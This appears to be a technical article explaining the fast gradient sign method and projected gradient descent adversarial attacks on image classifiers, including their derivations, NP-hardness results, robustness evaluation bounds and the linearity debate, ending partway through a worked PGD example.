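# The fast gradient sign method and projected-gradient attacks, and the worst-case perturbations they miss

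## The worst-case perturbation problem

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are algorithms that search for small changes to a neural network's input that make the network give a wrong answer. FGSM dates from 2014 and takes a single step. PGD, which became the standard attack after 2017, takes many small steps. Researchers use both to measure how easily someone could fool an image classifier, and run them during training to make networks harder to fool. Neither is guaranteed to find the most harmful small change, so a network can look safer under these attacks than it is.

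A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, which gives the altered input x + δ. If δ stays within an agreed size limit and the network misclassifies x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example.

### The classifier, its loss and the attacker

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

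The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it directly in terms of the logits z:

L(x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), with the sum running over every class i other than y.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The cross-entropy loss is about 0.13. The margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 2. If a perturbation changes the logits to 3, 4 and 0, the margin drops to −1, the loss rises to about 1.33, and the prediction changes to "dog".

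Training computes how the loss responds to each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each number in the input. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss grows when that value increases slightly. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

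Computing the gradient this way requires the weights, so these attacks assume a "white-box" attacker who knows everything about the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, bases this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A network that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not true.

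### Norm balls and budgets

Without a size limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose size, under a chosen measure, is at most ε. Three measures of size are common.

- In the ℓ∞ ball, no single entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Every pixel may change by up to ε at once.
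- In the ℓ2 ball, the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε.
- In the ℓ1 ball, the absolute values of the entries add up to at most ε, so the attacker can spend the whole allowance on one pixel or spread it thinly.

The same numerical size describes very different perturbations in different norms. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 entries. Changing all of them by 0.3 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.3, ℓ2 size 8.4 and ℓ1 size 235.2.

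The perturbed input x + δ must also be a valid image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel at 0.9 can rise only to 1, even if ε allows more, and a black pixel can only get lighter. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake therefore define the attacker's options as the overlap between the norm ball and the set of valid images. For the ℓ∞ ball, this overlap is still a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel.

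Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is ε = 0.3. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and its usual budget is 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels, about 3 per cent of the range. Researchers also report results at smaller budgets, commonly 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

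The norm ball is a crude stand-in for the idea that a small change should not alter what an image shows. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited as a description of real threats, since a real attacker might rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a network that fails even within the norm ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

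### Three versions of the problem

Researchers pose the attacker's task in three ways, and the differences matter when they compare results.

The inner maximisation asks for the perturbation in the norm ball that gives the highest loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

FGSM and PGD are approximate methods for maximizing the loss within a ball of fixed radius ε around the input x. The decision problem is to determine whether that ball contains any misclassified point and, if so, to find one, regardless of how confident the model is in the wrong answer. The smallest-perturbation problem is to find the misclassified input closest to x, with no fixed ε.

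The point of highest loss in a ball can be classified correctly even when an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the same ball. This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss then depends only on the margin, so maximising it finds an error if one exists. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer and a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but in between the answer can be either right or wrong. If all nine wrong classes score just below the true class, the loss is close to 2.30 and the answer is still right. If one wrong class scores just above the true class and the other eight score far below, the loss is about 0.69 and the answer is wrong.

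The decision problem and the smallest-perturbation problem are more closely related. Knowing the smallest perturbation answers the decision problem for every ε. Finding the smallest perturbation from answers to the decision problem takes a binary search over ε. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with an exact solver in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They started from an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack, used the solver to check whether a closer one existed, and repeated the check until the range of possible distances was less than 0.001 wide. Starting from a distance of 0.2 and halving the range each time, that takes eight solver calls.

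### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one does not

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by feeding x + δ to the network and checking that the output is wrong. If an attack fails, the ball may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which.

Random sampling does not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. They call robustness a "negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

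This asymmetry affects how to interpret robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the norm ball. If a network misclassifies 55 per cent of test inputs after an attack has perturbed them, its robust accuracy is at most 45 per cent. A verifier, a program that can prove that a ball contains no adversarial example, gives a lower bound: if it certifies 40 per cent of the inputs, robust accuracy is at least 40 per cent. Neither the attack nor the verifier settles the remaining 5 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that the loss at the point an attack returns is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A weak attack therefore understates the worst-case loss and overstates robust accuracy.

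The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on the network's training. Melis and colleagues compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first, trained on images perturbed by PGD, kept 41.99 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they recorded the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. That figure reflects the verifier's limits as much as the network's, and it provides almost no lower bound on the true robust accuracy. The second network, trained to be easy to verify, kept 36.69 per cent under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.84 per cent, so the true value is known to within a percentage point. This training reduced accuracy on unperturbed images to 53.69 per cent, compared with 73.55 for the first network.

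The upper bound on robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method has 51.31 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under fifty-step PGD, but 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack. The lower figure is a better estimate of worst-case accuracy, though it is still an upper bound.

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if the same attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting such an example in a near-copy of the defended network and running the attack on the copy. An attack that misses the planted example is too weak to support any claim about the original network. Finding it is less informative, because the original's adversarial examples may be harder to find.

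### Why nobody simply computes the answer

For networks with ReLU units, the decision problem is NP-complete. A ReLU, one of the most common units in neural networks, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for solving one would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

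Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published the result in *Reluplex*, a paper named after the solver it introduces. Each ReLU is in one of two states, passing its input on or outputting zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, for which the search is easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

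The proof that no shortcut avoids this, unless all NP problems are easy, uses ReLUs to represent logical operations. It reduces from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is satisfied. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − a computes "not a", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The clause outputs add up to the number of clauses only when every clause holds, so searching for an input that brings the network's output to that total amounts to searching for a solution to the 3SAT problem.

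Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Setting a, b and c each to one third makes the clause output 1 although none of them is true, so the construction needs extra ReLUs to rule such values out. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws of this kind in the original argument and repaired them without changing its conclusion.

Later work has shown that the problem stays hard under most of the obvious simplifications. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, although it becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes hardness for any input region with some volume, however small.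 Approximating the answer can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest perturbation in the ℓ1 norm within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves the result most directly relevant to attackers, that finding an ℓ∞ adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. This formalizes the asymmetry between attacks and proofs. An adversarial example is itself short evidence that one exists, but no one knows of equally short evidence for every case in which none exists.

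FGSM and PGD both run in a small, predictable number of steps. If the usual beliefs about NP are right, there must be networks and inputs on which they miss adversarial examples that exist, and no change that keeps them fast can fix this for every network and input. We can't infer from the theorem how often this happens, because it concerns the worst network anyone could construct, and the proofs use networks built to encode logic problems. Katz and colleagues' solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search, and it proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks despite the 2³⁰⁰ bound. How much the attacks miss on ordinary trained networks has to be determined by experiment.

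### Training against the worst case

The inner maximisation takes its name from its place inside a larger problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing the network's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ the average, over inputs x with true classes y, of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimisation. Adversarial training approximates this in practice. At each step, an attack perturbs the training images, and the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the attack found the true maximum every time, a low final loss would guarantee robustness on the training images. Real attacks fall short of the maximum, so the trainer minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss,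 and the network may learn to resist only that particular attack. Solving the whole problem exactly looks harder still. Marro and Lombardi showed that finding weights that make a network robust on even one input belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be strictly harder than NP.

An attack can miss the worst-case perturbation for four reasons. First, a gradient describes the loss surface only around one point, and the surface can bend before the edge of the perturbation ball. Second, the search may stop at a low local maximum, or use steps too long or too short to reach a higher one. Third, the attack may maximize an unsuitable loss, one that increases in directions that never change the network's prediction. Fourth, the gradients may be zero, noisy or misleading, which leaves even a long search without a useful direction.

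## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM computes one gradient, at the original input, and then changes every pixel by the full budget ε, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived this rule by replacing the loss with a linear function, for which the inner maximisation is easy to solve exactly.

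### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x. For a small perturbation, the loss is close to its first-order Taylor expansion,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ,

where g · δ is the inner product, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all d entries of the input. The term L(x, y) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g · δ as large as possible.

The ℓ∞ ball limits each entry of δ separately, to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|, and together the choices give

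δ = ε · sign(g),

which raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Only the signs of the gradient matter. A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as a pixel with a huge one, because moving it costs nothing under this norm. If an entry is exactly zero, the sign function returns zero and the pixel stays where it is.

The argument also holds when x + δ must be a valid image, because the allowed region is still a box. Clipping each pixel of x + ε · sign(g) to the range from 0 to 1 exactly maximises the linearised loss over that box.

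The other two norms lead to different steps. In the ℓ2 ball, the inner product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the step is the gradient rescaled to length ε. In the ℓ1 ball, each unit of change to pixel i can raise the linearised loss by |gᵢ|, so the best step changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient, by ε.

| Ball | Most damaging step for a linear loss | Rise in the linear loss |
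|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε · sign(gₖ) on the entry k with the largest absolute gradient, zero elsewhere | ε‖g‖∞ |

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, gave a step for each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but their ℓ1 formula omits the sign, so the step can go the wrong way. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) includes the sign. All three steps are cases of one formula for the ℓp norm, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives the ℓ1 step as a limit of it. In this formula, each entry of δ has the sign of gᵢ and a size proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). As p grows, the power tends to 0 and all entries become equal in size. At p = 2 the power is 1, so δ is proportional to g. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit, and every entry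 shrinks to 0 except the one where |gᵢ| is largest.

A step designed for one norm is a poor choice under another. Huang and colleagues compared the sign step with the rescaled gradient at equal ℓ2 lengths, up to 4, on a small convolutional network that classified 99.1 per cent of held-out MNIST digits correctly. The rescaled gradient lowered accuracy considerably more, because the sign step uses up ℓ2 length on pixels that hardly affect the loss.

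### The case where the step is exact

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for binary logistic regression. This classifier computes a logit z = w · x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant, and predicts class +1 if z is positive and −1 if z is negative. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−yz)), where y is the true class, either +1 or −1.

The loss is nonlinear, but it always falls as yz rises, so minimising yz maximises the loss. A perturbation δ changes yz by y(w · δ). By the same entry-by-entry argument as before, the most this can lower yz within the ℓ∞ ball is ε‖w‖₁, at δ = −yε · sign(w). FGSM gives the same δ, because the gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of −yw, so its sign is −y · sign(w).

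For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3) might give an input of class +1 a logit of 1.5. The absolute weights add up to 6.5, so with ε = 0.25 the logit can drop by at most 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.625. FGSM achieves this drop with δ = (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25), which lowers the logit to −0.125 and changes the prediction.

The box has 16 corners, one for each combination of signs, and this is the only one that changes the prediction. An attacker who picked a corner at random would therefore succeed one time in 16. The next most damaging corner differs only in the third entry, which has the smallest weight. Reversing that entry raises the logit by 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, to +0.125.

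The linear approximation is inaccurate even here. It predicts that the step will raise the loss from about 0.20 to 0.50, but the loss actually rises to 0.76. FGSM still finds the maximum because it only needs the approximation to identify the right corner, not to predict the loss there accurately.

The same weights show how much the budget depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is the logit divided by the norm in the last column of the table. This size is 1.5/6.5 ≈ 0.23 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1.5/3.77 ≈ 0.40 in ℓ2 and 1.5/3 = 0.5 in ℓ1.

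With three or more classes, the guarantee no longer holds even for a linear classifier, because the loss depends on several differences between logits and one perturbation usually cannot make all of them worse at once.

### Why the damage grows with the number of pixels

Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of m. The sign step changes the logit by εmn, but the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is ε regardless of n. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that in high dimensions, many changes too small to notice can add up to one large change in the output.

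The small pixel changes add up because each has the harmful sign, whereas random noise mostly cancels out. If each of n pixels moves by +ε or −ε at random, the expected change in the logit is zero, and the typical change is about εm√n when the weights all have a size of about m. The sign step then changes the logit 28 times as much as typical noise of the same ℓ∞ size on an MNIST image with 784 pixels, and about 55 times as much on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries. Training on noise helps correspondingly little. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without noise.

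The worst-case change grows in proportion to n if weights keep their size as images get larger. But Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that practitioners normally start training with weights whose typical size shrinks like 1/√n, to keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale. The worst-case change then grows like √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of ReLU networks before training. To test it after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, although strong adversarial training flattened the trend and eventually removed it.

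Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the logit of the unperturbed image can grow with n too, in which case the effect of the attack doesn't grow relative to the logit it has to overcome. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, and both had a 2.7 per cent error rate. Getting 99 per cent of the digits misclassified took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 each in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

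The two results are compatible because they concern different weights. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers had learned weights that looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. With such weights, the pixels of a real digit contribute to the logit almost as consistently as the attack does. Random weights have no such relation to the image, so the clean logit grows only like m√n while the attack's effect grows like mn. Deep networks trained without much regularisation seem to keep some of this difference in growth, which would explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grew with image size but stopped growing under stronger regularisation.

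### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of classifier, including softmax classifiers and maxout networks. A softmax classifier is the many-class version of logistic regression, with one linear score per class. In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so the network is made of linear pieces, like a ReLU network.

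| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on unperturbed digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images that the researchers preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with the budget of 8/255 that later became usual. A perturbation with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST is visible, but people can still read the digits because almost every pixel is close to black or white. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label predicted by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier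 of the time.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so 99 per cent is that model's true worst-case error within the box. For the maxout network on MNIST, 89.4 per cent is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. The experiments could not show how far the true figure lies above it, because nobody had yet trained these networks to resist attack, and a crude method already made most of their predictions wrong. The differences between attacks matter more on networks that resist the crude ones, including those that Goodfellow and colleagues and others later trained on FGSM examples.

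### How far the step can fall short

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, used Taylor's theorem to show that the loss after the sign step is within order ε² of its maximum over the ℓ∞ ball, and that the same holds for the rescaled gradient step in the ℓ2 ball. The bound on this gap depends on how fast the gradient changes.

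Suppose the gradient is β-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, meaning that moving the input an ℓ2 distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. Then the error of the first-order expansion is at most (β/2)‖δ‖₂². Perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball have ℓ2 length at most ε√d, which they reach at the corners, so the error anywhere in the ball is at most βε²d/2.

This error can hurt FGSM twice. The loss at the point FGSM chooses may be lower than the expansion predicts, by up to βε²d/2. The loss at the true worst case may be higher than predicted by the same amount. FGSM picks the point with the highest predicted loss, so the two errors together limit its shortfall:

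maximum loss in the ball − loss at the FGSM point ≤ βε²d.

The factor β measures the curvature of the loss. If it is zero, the loss is linear and the step is exact. Because ε is squared, halving the budget cuts the bound to a quarter but only halves the predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁, so a single step works better in small balls. The factor d appears because the corners of a high-dimensional box are far from its centre, even when its sides are short.

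At the usual budgets, ε²d is 70.6 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, about 3.0 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and about 0.19 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. For the same curvature, the MNIST bound is more than 20 times as loose as the CIFAR-10 bound at 8/255, although each CIFAR-10 image has almost four times as many entries.

The bound covers the worst case, and the actual shortfall is often smaller. For example, a single input might have loss f(δ) = δ − δ², where δ can range from −1 to 1. The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. The gain under the linear approximation would be 1, but the step overshoots the maximum loss of 0.25 at δ = 0.5.

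The curvature constant in this example is β = 2, so the bound on the shortfall is 2, eight times the actual shortfall of 0.25. If the budget were 0.5 or less, FGSM would be exact, because the loss rises all the way to the edge of the ball. If the budget were 1.5, the full step would end at a loss of −0.75, lower than the starting loss. If the total loss is the sum of d such functions, one per pixel, FGSM misses d/4.

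ReLU networks don't satisfy the assumption behind the bound. Their logits are linear as long as no ReLU changes state, so the logits have zero curvature at almost every point. But when a ReLU switches on or off, the gradient jumps over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite β works. For example, suppose the loss rises with slope 1 until δ = 0.1 and then falls with slope −1. Its curvature at δ = 0 is zero, and the kink can't be detected from the gradient there. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM steps past the kink and ends at a loss 0.05 below where it started.

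A looser version of the bound still holds. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses an inequality in which the error of the first-order expansion is at most the length of the perturbation times G, the largest change in the gradient within that distance. Applying it at both points, as before, limits FGSM's shortfall to 2ε√d · G. If thousands of ReLUs switch and each changes the gradient slightly, G can be small even though no β exists, but an attacker who has computed only one gradient does not know G.

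Adding the second-order term to the expansion would be an obvious fix, but the resulting quadratic function is hard to maximise over a box. The same difficulty arises in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020), which addresses the related problem of bounding the damage from rounding a network's weights. The usual approximation, which comes from work on dividing graphs into two groups, requires a lot of computation for large inputs.

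### Are neural networks "too linear"?

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear approximation to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks are too linear to resist many small changes that all push the output in the same direction. Designers choose nearly linear units such as ReLUs because they make networks easier to train. The group that first described adversarial examples, in 2013, had suggested that the examples sit in rare pockets scattered throughout the input space, which the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes possible.

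They offered two kinds of evidence besides the success of FGSM itself. First, they moved an MNIST digit steadily along the FGSM direction. The maxout network's logits changed in long straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. Second, they gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to other classifiers. When a linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that is confident only near certain stored points.

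Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity directly. Their algorithm, ExactLine, takes a straight line between two inputs and finds every point on it where the network switches from one linear piece to another. It starts with the first layer, calculates where each ReLU's input crosses zero, and cuts the line there. It then repeats this within each segment, layer by layer. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the computation usually takes seconds.

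They ran ExactLine on the lines from test images to FGSM examples that changed the prediction, and compared the density of linear pieces with the density along random directions. They found many pieces, whereas a network that was truly linear around each image would have only one. For normally trained networks in one comparison, the median density along the FGSM direction was 1.36 times that along a random direction, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. These networks were therefore typically less linear along the direction FGSM chose using a linear approximation than along a random one.

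Neighbouring pieces could have almost the same slope, so counting pieces can exaggerate how nonlinear the network is. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the later pieces. The error averaged more than 250 per cent across images. They concluded that the tangent plane at the image is a poor approximation of the network in these regions and that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

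The measurement is strong evidence that the problem FGSM solves is not nearly the right one on ordinary networks, but it is weaker evidence about why FGSM fools them. The gain along a line depends only on the gradient's component along that line, so the rest of the gradient can change greatly without affecting it. A network can therefore be linear enough in one direction for the attack to cause an error, yet so non-linear elsewhere that another corner of the box is a much worse perturbation for the network.

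The same distinction appears in theory for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient is enough for such networks, within limits on their width. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth by showing that these are nearly linear in a fairly large ball. The perturbation needed is smaller than the input by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the input dimension. They also proved that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with the input dimension computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and proved near-linearity only along the gradient, which was all they needed.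 These theorems cover untrained networks and use the gradient itself, with the ℓ2 norm, rather than its sign. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

Experiments on trained networks give mixed evidence on whether linearity explains adversarial examples. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots in which the decision boundaries of a CIFAR-10 network look nearly straight around many images, though each plot covers only the gradient direction and one random direction. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), removing ReLUs from the later layers of a network made the adversarial examples computed on it more effective against other networks, as one would expect if different networks share a linear component. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*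 (2020) suggests that linearity alone may not account for the loss of accuracy, and finds a stronger effect when linearity is combined with the requirement that output probabilities sum to one.

Linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100-by-100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier trained on these images uses only the right half. The only efficient way to change its output is to turn that half from black to white or from white to black, which changes what the image shows. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

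Measurements with ExactLine also showed that networks trained to resist attacks, either with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds on the network's outputs, had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. These networks were both more robust and more linear, which seems to conflict with the diagnosis that vulnerable networks are "too linear". The ε‖g‖₁ formula explains how both can be true, because a nearly linear network is hard to attack if its gradient is small.

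*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that no explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted. It attributes them at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by making small changes to many others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar account using PGD attacks.

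How well a single step performs depends mostly on the size of the ball, and it can be judged without settling the cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences and found that the average gradient norm almost completely determined how vulnerable each network was, regardless of the defence. Penalising large gradients worked about as well as training on PGD examples. Both findings suggest that the first-order term dominates, but the perturbation budget was only 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, less than a sixth of 8/255. At 8/255 the predicted gain is about six times as large, and the βε²d bound on what FGSM can miss is about 39 times as large.

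## Iterated attacks and projected gradient descent

FGSM computes one gradient, at the original input, and uses its whole perturbation budget in a single step. An iterated attack such as PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can change direction where the loss surface curves.

### The algorithm

For an ℓ∞ ball, PGD takes an input x with true class y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T.

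1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, or set δ to zero, and clip x + δ to valid pixel values.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at the current point x + δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project δ onto the norm ball, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation in the ball.
5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until T steps are complete, then return x + δ.

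The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be a better name. The word "descent" comes from treating the problem as minimising the negative of the loss.

In most descriptions, the attack returns the last point, but the loss can fall from one step to the next, so an earlier point may be better. Keeping the point with the highest loss, or stopping at the first misclassified one, takes at most one extra forward pass, because the gradient computation already gives the logits at every point except the last.

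The projection depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ ball it cuts each entry back separately:

δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).

In the ℓ2 ball it shortens the whole perturbation if that is too long:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, and no change otherwise.

With ε = 0.2, for example, projecting the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) onto the ℓ∞ ball gives (0.2, 0.2), and projecting it onto the ℓ2 ball gives (0.12, 0.16). Only the ℓ2 projection preserves the direction. The ℓ2 attack also uses a different step in line 3, the gradient rescaled to length α.

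For the ℓ∞ ball, lines 4 and 5 together give the nearest point that satisfies both limits, as Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. For the ℓ2 ball, clipping after the projection keeps δ inside the ball because it only moves pixels back towards their original values. However, the result may not be the nearest allowed point.

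### Three steps on two pixels

Take an input with two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.9), and a budget of ε = 0.2. The first pixel can change by anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The second can fall by 0.2 but rise by only 0.1, because no pixel can exceed 1. Suppose the loss is

L = 2 + δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 15δ₁δ₂,

which has the gradient (1 − 15δ₂, 2 − 15δ₁).

At the original input the gradient is (1, 2), so FGSM raises both pixels, and after clipping δ = (0.2, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.4 there, but the actual loss is 2.1 because the last term of the formula cancels most of the predicted increase.

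PGD with α = 0.15 might start at the random point δ = (−0.1, 0), where the loss is 1.9. Its first three steps are as follows.

| Step | Gradient | δ after the signed step | δ after projection and clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3.5) | (0.05, 0.15) | (0.05, 0.1) | 2.175 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1.25) | (−0.1, 0.25) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 2.25 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 3.5) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 2.3 |

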